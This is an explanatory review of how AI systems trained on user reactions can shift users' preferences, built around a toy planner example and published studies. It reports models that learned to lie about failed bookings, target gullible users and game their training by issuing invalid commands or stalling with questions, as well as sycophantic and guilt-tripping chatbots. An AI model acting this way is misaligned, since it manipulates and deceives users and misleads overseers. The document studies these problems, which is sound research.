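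These parts need not be separate in the code. The assistant that learned from users' ratings to flatter them needed no explicit forecast. Training can also change the description of the user. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) trains a written user profile together with a component that makes decisions to maximise a reward. The profile must both answer informative questions about the user and help raise the reward. If the reward were minutes of conversation, the profile could come to record when the user is easiest to keep talking.

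Even so, a user model may not reveal the target it serves. A company could change the planner's target from getting people where they want to go to keeping them in conversation, without changing anything the planner has stored about them.

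## What happens when users' reactions train the system

Companies often use people's reactions to improve their AI systems. For example, the planner's maker might count how often users accept its suggestions and train it to raise that number. If users accept more suggestions once their wishes have changed, training can lead the planner to change their wishes, even though nobody at the company intended it.

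### Ten evenings

Suppose the planner suggests either "call a friend" or "talk to me" each evening. The user accepts "call a friend" with probability 0.6, however often the planner suggests it. The probability of accepting "talk to me" starts at 0.5, but each suggestion makes talking to the planner more familiar and raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.9.

| Suggestion every evening | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Each of evenings 5–10 | Expected total |
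|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a friend | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Talk to me | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.0 |

A planner that looks one evening ahead suggests calling a friend, because the user accepts that suggestion with probability 0.6 and "talk to me" with probability 0.5. It makes the same choice every evening, since the user never gets used to "talk to me". A planner rewarded for total acceptances over ten evenings does better by always suggesting "talk to me". This gets slightly fewer expected acceptances on the first evening, but the totals are equal after three evenings (1.8 each) and "talk to me" is ahead from the fourth.

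At the start the user was more likely to call a friend than to talk to the planner, and by the end the reverse was true. If these probabilities reflect what the user wants, the planner has caused a preference shift. The engineers rewarded only acceptances and included nothing about friends or loneliness. The acceptance rate in their records rises, as it would if the planner were simply getting better at its job.

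The planner can learn this without understanding loneliness. During reinforcement learning, it can try both suggestions on many users, and the training algorithm credits each with the acceptances that follow, including those on later evenings. "Talk to me" gets credit for the later acceptances it made more likely, so training makes the planner suggest it more often.

Even a planner that plans only one evening ahead can reach the same result. If it offers "talk to me" twice, by chance or to collect data, the probability rises to 0.7. After that, talking is the better choice even for a single evening.

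### Choosing between two fixed versions

The company could get the same result without training anything. Suppose it writes two scripts, one that always suggests calling a friend and one that always says "talk to me", and gives each to 1,000 users for ten evenings. Users accept the first suggestion about 6,000 times and the second about 8,000 times, so the company releases the "talk to me" script to everyone. Neither script plans or learns, but by the causal test for agents, the script and the company's way of choosing versions together form an agent.

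In this example, the length of the trial has the effect that planning would otherwise have. If the trial had lasted only one evening, the company would have counted about 600 acceptances against 500 and kept the friend script.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found this effect of selection in simple learning programs. They point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. (A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called performative.) Ordinary training may give a program no way to learn the second method, and Krueger and colleagues studied what would make it learnable.

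In one test, a program chooses each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point next round, much as "talk to me" loses a little tonight and gains more later. Programs trained only on the current round's score almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then trained many programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each program was still trained only on the current round's score.

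This happened even when the selection step compared scores from a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is still collecting the bonus. A company could make the same mistake with the planner. If it compares last night's acceptances among people who have used each script for a month, it finds 0.9 for talking and 0.6 for calling a friend. Measuring only one evening doesn't prevent this mistake, because the script has already changed the users by then.

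Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Its readers became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and came back more often if they liked the topic. Selection between recommenders made predictions more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further and faster, and the mix of readers changed faster. Similarly, the planner's acceptance rate could rise without anybody changing their mind if people who would rather phone their friends delete the app.

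The researchers built the simulated readers to drift. The experiment therefore shows that selection can increase such drift, but it doesn't show how much real readers change.

### Whose wishes should count

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much such drift might harm users. They simulated people whose tastes move towards what the recommender seems likely to offer. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, and one that looked only one step ahead scored 5.71. But when the researchers valued the same choices by the tastes users had at the start, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the one-step recommender scored 1.99. Both recommenders had pushed users' tastes in the same direction, but the long-term one had pushed them much further.

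Carroll and colleagues then trained a recommender to do well by three standards at once: users' current tastes, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if it had shown them items at random. Engagement fell to 5.28, but value measured by users' starting tastes rose to 6.21. The method also discourages changes that users might welcome. They had chosen a setting where a recommender would do better by changing people's tastes, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

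*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a later paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), examines which of a person's changing wishes a system ought to serve. It starts from the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a system's action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. It adds a variable $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$. The system influences the person if $\theta$ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

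A recommender that collects clicks as they come in is, in effect, maximising what they call real-time reward over $H$ steps:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, and each step is scored by the person's judgement at that step. In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later one +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him.

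Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to the ten evenings, on the assumptions that the acceptance probability measures how much the user values a suggestion, that doing nothing is worth zero, and that the user's wishes wouldn't change without the planner.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Favoured suggestion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
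| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Talk to me | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Talk to me | Ignores all earlier judgements |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Call a friend | Can lock in early wishes |
| Natural shifts | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Call a friend | Gives up on improving on that development |
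| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Call a friend | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, one step at a time | Call a friend | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | The one the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every judgement the user could come to hold | Either | May permit only doing nothing |

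The four objectives that favour calling a friend can also prevent a change that looks desirable. Suppose the suggestions are "watch television" and "go to choir practice" instead, with the same probabilities. The user is now a shy person who would come to love singing, and the same four objectives favour television. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling one of their own examples so that the influence looks desirable, with the mathematics unchanged. A designer could not tell the choir case from the companion case using only a record of which suggestions the user accepted.

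Serving a person's original wishes can also go badly for that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man dreams of being a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises reward as judged by his original wishes encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

Unambiguous benefit is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a way of behaving only if every version of the person that the system could produce would judge that behavior at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory.

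These toy examples show only that each objective can fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. That is a fair point, but friends usually aren't rewarded each time someone accepts their suggestion.

### Language models trained on approval

The planner in the example can use only two phrases, but a language model can find its own ways of winning approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users. Before this training, the main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behaved well in nearly all the test situations, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour. For instance, it told users that failed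 bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

In another experiment, users talked to a chatbot about problems such as drug use. Only 2 percent of users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, and the background information on these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when the background information didn't mention gullibility. The system combined a model of the user with a training objective based on users' reactions, and nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people.

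Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original. Adding safety training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the mix, and could make the test scores look better. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the trained model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

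Williams and colleagues built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that one of their settings was unrealistic. The results are better evidence of how training on flawed feedback affects a system than of how often real people give such feedback.

Meta later trained a chatbot on the reactions of its real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, which people attach to about one reply in a thousand. They trained a program to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version trained without them. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. That version's helpfulness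 score fell by 16 percent.

The chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. A company that wants long conversations would be unlikely to choose this behavior. Training on reactions doesn't always produce a clingy chatbot, and the result can depend on when users happen to react.

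Han and colleagues also found that predicted hearts closely matched changes in actual hearts across ten earlier versions (correlation 0.95). They suggest using the predictions, together with checks on helpfulness and safety, to decide which versions to release. They counted hearts but didn't ask people what they wanted before and after, so finding out whether anyone's preferences shifted would take trials designed to measure that.

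Cursor, which makes software for programmers, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training.

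Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated environments, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is fairly convincing for code, since a programmer can run it and usually wants it to work regardless of what Composer does. But the argument doesn't hold for the ten evenings, because acceptances there reflect what the user wants each evening, and the planner raises them by changing what the user wants. Retraining this fast can also make an inspection out of date within hours.

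### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on users' reactions going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

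OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory of the user increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its account doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes, so it can't show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

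OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' reactions had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

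By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It also promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when trials with users go well.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. Affirming replies tend to do well in short evaluations, and a model trained on them can fail to distinguish supporting a person from endorsing their beliefs. The paper cites reports of users who were frightened by their own delusions while a chatbot kept affirming them.

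OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But if people come to like being flattered, their long-term satisfaction will be high too. In the ten-evenings example, the planner that best achieves long-term acceptance is the one that replaces the user's friends.

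### Looking only one step ahead

The opposite remedy is to reward a system only for the immediate result of each action. Training would then not reward the planner for giving up an acceptance tonight to gain more next week.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why neither a short nor a long horizon is always safer. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps, and it gives influence more time to benefit the system. But it can also reveal delayed downsides. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

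A short horizon also does little to prevent influence that works immediately. Williams and colleagues trained their models on conversations of only one or two turns, and the models still learned to lie and to target vulnerable users. The thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used were also reactions to individual replies.

Selection between versions can bring long-term incentives back, as it did in the cooperation test. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from a program's actions would go to the next program in that copy. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news recommender.

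A system that looks only one step ahead may also be less useful. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to keep some foresight. The system maximises only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of where the action is likely to lead. The overseer must judge before seeing the real outcome, because rewarding real outcomes would bring back the incentive to manipulate them. For the planner, an overseer might give "talk to me" a low score on the first evening because it could end up replacing the user's time with friends. The method depends on the overseer foreseeing such effects. If the overseer is the user, the planner can still learn to say whatever wins approval.

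### Ignoring influence through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a system that can plan ahead but gets no credit for results it achieves by changing people's preferences. The paper calls preferences a "delicate" part of the world because it is hard to say which ones a system should encourage, and manipulating them can easily do harm.

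Normally, the score of an action $a$ depends on the preferences that result from it, $Z_a$. Farquhar and colleagues replace these with $Z_{\bar a}$, the preferences the person would have had if the system had taken a default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_a) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

If the planner's default is to suggest calling a friend, the user never gets used to talking to it, and the probability of accepting "talk to me" stays at 0.5. Ten offers to talk then score 5.0 instead of 8.0. Calling a friend scores 6.0, so the planner suggests that instead. An earlier proposal to reward recommenders for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions is a special case of this method.

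In one of their examples, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective goes the long way, because it gets no credit for moving the person. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, even because the agent accidentally bumped into them, the agent takes the short path.

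The planner could behave the same way. Suppose it offers "talk to me" twice by mistake, and the probability rises to 0.7. If it then starts from the user's current preferences, talking to it scores higher than calling a friend, so it keeps suggesting that. The user's preference then rises to 0.9 as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning unlikely to change for the worse unless something is trying to change them.

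In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, the method slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones showed them the same topics more often.

The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers have to estimate what a person would have wanted if the system had acted differently, and experiments alone generally can't settle this beyond a single step. They also have to observe preferences at least partly and decide which parts of a person's life are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the recommender, reasoning that it is fine to earn loyalty through good service. That is reasonable for a news site, but designers of a companion app may need to protect users'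 loyalty in particular.

A path-specific objective in training also doesn't restrict how the company chooses between planners afterwards. If it trains five planners this way and releases the one with the most acceptances after a month, it again favours whichever planner happened to change its users most. To avoid this, the company would have to use consequence-invariant training, in which a system is never rewarded or selected for the effects of its deployed outputs. The company could then no longer choose a planner by how many of its suggestions people accept.

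## What studies of users have measured

In the ten-evenings example, the user comes to prefer the planner because the assumed probabilities guarantee it. Only experiments with real people can show whether anything similar happens in practice. For each experiment, it helps to ask whether people's beliefs, desires or dependence on the system changed, and whether the system's adaptation caused the change. A chatbot can be persuasive or good company without adapting to anyone, so researchers need to compare an adaptive chatbot with an otherwise identical fixed one before attributing an effect to adaptation. Few have made this comparison.

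### Persuasion with and without personal information

A simple way to make a chatbot adapt is to give it facts about the person it is talking to. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates with either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

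When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was 22 percent, which could easily be chance. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it.

After finding a calculation error, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in an *Author Correction*, withdrew their original conclusion that GPT-4 won because it had personal information about people, although these figures suggest it. In the direct comparison, personal information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent. GPT-4 held only 150 debates with the information and 150 without it, too few to show whether it helped a great deal or not at all.

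*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Without personalisation, a conversation moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

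Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to the calculation that makes manipulation possible. They trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3 in open models, and 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8 in commercial ones. At least in the open models, learning from thousands of strangers' reactions increased persuasion several times as much as knowing about the person in the conversation.

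This comparison is unusually clean because the two versions of each model differed only in whether a program selected their replies for persuasive effect. The effects can also last. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original change remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Conversation allows some adaptation, because a chatbot can answer the objections a person raises. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the difference may be due to people seeing more arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic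 one.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that charity appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A planner with a mistaken user model might therefore persuade its user less than one with no user model.

The largest effect of live adaptation comes from a very small experiment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size at each turn. People moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the data than when it did not (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations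 with the data and 12 of 46 without.

However, the version without the data also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. That difference in instructions may have caused some of the effect. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions, which could have made it sound more confident. A better comparison would have kept the instruction and given the chatbot another person's heart rate.

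All these experiments except the one on charity measured opinions, mostly within minutes. People can change their opinions about school uniforms without changing what they want from life. Even large, well-controlled persuasion trials therefore provide little evidence about preference shifts.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments on sycophancy come closer to measuring what people want from one another. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people who discussed interpersonal conflicts with a sycophantic model and with a less flattering one. The sycophantic model made people less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted it more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again. It also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may be one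 reason people were less willing to repair the conflict.

Willingness after one conversation may not last. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. All three ran on GPT-4o and differed in how they responded to the user's views.

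By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

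The result looks like the start of a preference shift, since people became less inclined to turn to friends relative to the chatbot. A three-week trial cannot show whether they would eventually see less of their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics where flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so effects in ordinary use may be smaller.

The sycophantic chatbot tailored its replies to agree with each message, but none of the chatbots kept any memory between conversations, and nobody retrained them on participants' reactions. A system can therefore change how people feel about their friends without learning about its users over time.

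Users' choices can still favour such a system. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic style was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that released whichever version users preferred after a short trial would therefore release the sycophantic one.

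### Weeks of conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots. Its measures included loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues note that some people turn to chatbots because they are lonely. If heavy users are lonelier than light ones, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have written more because they were already lonely. Random assignment can't settle which, because participants largely decide for themselves how much to write.

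*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of chatbot warmth. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. The versions, made by adjusting the model's internal activity, ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user. The researchers also randomised whether the model remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed emotional matters or politics.

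After adjusting for what they had wanted at the start, people who had one of the friendlier versions ended the month with a stronger wish to seek companionship from AI in future, by 5.83 points on a 100-point scale (interval 3.20 to 8.46). In a separate group who talked to the model only once, the friendlier versions had no significant effect on this wish a month later. This is probably the best direct evidence so far that talking to an AI system can change people's preferences.

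People came to want the model more even as they enjoyed it less. They found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one.

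In the trial, friendlier versions improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.53 points more than colder ones did, though this benefit shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, or to social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. People who talked about their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

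Kirk and colleagues cite earlier reports that chatbots reduce loneliness and even suicidal thoughts. Their own results don't rule this out for people who need company most. The participants were a cross-section of the public, many of whom presumably had plenty of friends, so the average could hide either benefit or harm to a lonely minority. A trial that recruited only lonely people would be more informative, and it would need to compare the chatbot with another way of spending the time, such as meeting someone.

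Memory didn't make the chatbot more engaging or change people's health, although people clearly noticed it. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 3 points out of 100. The friendly style shifted the same measure by 14 points.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, also found few effects of personalisation. For five days, 992 people each talked to one of three chatbots about their relationships: one with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier conversations, and one with a profile based on a long questionnaire. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate. After the study, people whose chatbot had no personal information or had conversation summaries were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Comfort with asking friends and experts did not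 drop similarly among people whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile.

This is close to the comparison between adaptive and fixed systems the question requires, but the two personalised chatbots also had instructions on how to personalise, which the third did not. On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from the chatbot with memory, although it had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions themselves may have been the reason.

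Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed effects the size of those in the sycophancy trial. They also told the models not to guess at traits that people hadn't stated, so the trial didn't test behavior like that of the planner that works out from bookings that its user is lonely.

The two trials suggest that a few weeks of memory affect people less than a friendly manner does. Adaptation could still contribute to that effect, because training on people's reactions may produce the friendly manner. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama model on ratings that people around the world had given to chatbots' replies. Two years later, 530 of those people returned for a blind comparison of the tuned model, an untuned version, and a version that only had a description of them in its instructions.

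Participants preferred the tuned models. Tuning had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63 points on ten-point scales, and people gave higher ratings to replies with more of either. Most of the gain came from learning what people in general reward, since a model tuned to each person's own ratings scored only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than one tuned on everyone's ratings together.

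One experiment found that training on ratings makes a model friendlier, and another found that a friendlier model makes people want more AI companionship. If both effects hold for the same product, adaptation to many users would shift each user's preferences, even though the copy each person uses never changes. Nobody has tested both steps together on one system, and the two experiments used different models and different measures of friendliness. In the steering trial, participants found the friendliest version less appealing than a moderately friendly one, so training on ratings might not make a model as friendly as possible.

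### Companion apps and real conversations

Participants in trials talk to a chatbot because researchers pay them. Studies of real products avoid this problem, but they make it harder to establish causes.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, examined how companion apps such as Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz respond when a user says goodbye. In an audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play users who chatted for a while and then said goodbye. They sorted the apps' manipulative replies into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others pressed the user with questions to keep them from leaving.

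An audit like this shows how an app responds when someone tries to leave, which a survey of users might miss. But simulated users can't become lonely or attached, so the audit can't show how the answers affect people. It also can't show where the tactics came from. A writer may have put them into a character's instructions, or training may have favoured them because they kept people talking.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that using it might leave people less in control of their own lives. In some conversations, Claude encouraged users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it had heard about only from the user, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

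Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and became more common over time. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even a rate well below one in a thousand would amount to many conversations.

The study judges the potential for disempowerment from transcripts and doesn't follow people to find out whether they lost anything. A transcript may not show whether someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their mother has been avoiding her for years or is just bad at writing. The increase over time could come from changes in Claude or from users bringing it more personal problems.

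The most useful finding for the question of adaptation is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. These ratings resemble the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI used for GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues' result doesn't show that ratings caused Claude's behaviour, but it suggests that a company that trained on approval alone would get more of these conversations.

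### A trial that would isolate adaptation

The missing experiment would compare versions of one system that differ only in how they adapt to users. Researchers could recruit people who have recently moved to a city and randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the planner for a year. All four would start with the same model, instructions, memory and appearance.

| Version | What changes during the year |
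|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing, apart from the notes in its memory |
| Adaptive | Retrains on its own user's reactions, to lengthen conversations |
| Borrowed | Receives the updates that another user's adaptive planner has learned |
| Goal-led | Retrains on its own user's progress towards goals they set at the start |

The difference between the adaptive and frozen groups would be the total effect of retraining for longer conversations. A borrowed planner changes as often as an adaptive one and has learned as much about keeping someone talking, but it learned this from a different user. If it changes people as much as the adaptive version does, the planners have mostly learned tricks that work on everyone, and if it changes them much less, the fit to the individual matters. The goal-led version would show whether the trouble comes from any retraining on users or only from retraining for longer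 conversations.

Before anyone sees a planner, and every month afterwards, the researchers would ask people what they want from their evenings and which changes in themselves they would welcome. They would also offer real choices, such as a paid dinner with a friend or an equally valuable reward for an evening with the planner, because what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. In the last two months, everybody would get the frozen version. If people from the adaptive group still chose the planner over their friends, the change in what they wanted would have outlasted the adaptive behaviour that caused it.

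The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For an effect like the fall in social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial ($d = 0.2$), that is about 390 per group. For one half that size it is about 1,570, or nearly 6,300 people across the four versions, before allowing for those who drop out during the year.

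A study of retraining on many users' reactions needs a different design, because all the users share one model. Researchers could divide users into forty communities, retrain a separate model for each of twenty communities on its members' reactions, and give the other twenty the frozen model. Because members of a community would all use the same model, adding communities would help much more than adding people to each one.

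Training a planner to keep lonely people talking would be hard to justify, even with their consent. An ethics board would probably insist on close monitoring and rules for stopping early, which would limit how much harm the trial could detect. But companies already compare versions of their chatbots on live users, as Meta did with the one it trained on heart emojis. Such a company could keep one randomly chosen group on a frozen version for a year, and ask people in every group what they want at the start and end of the year.

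## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without regard to its effects

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed training an AI only to explain a fixed body of data, so that it never learns from its effect on users. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. The design is meant to meet the goal condition through how the system is trained.

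Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), blames models' unwanted goals on two stages of ordinary training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Developers then reward them partly for replies that human raters approve of, which encourages sycophancy.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described an alternative that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check actions that AI agents propose. The proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and 15 co-authors published in July 2026, supplies the mathematics, mostly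 for one component, the Predictor.

### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, whether or not the text is true. The Predictor would learn from records that separate facts from claims. Its dataset would list direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim someone made, with the source and date. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, without listing the acceleration itself as a fact.

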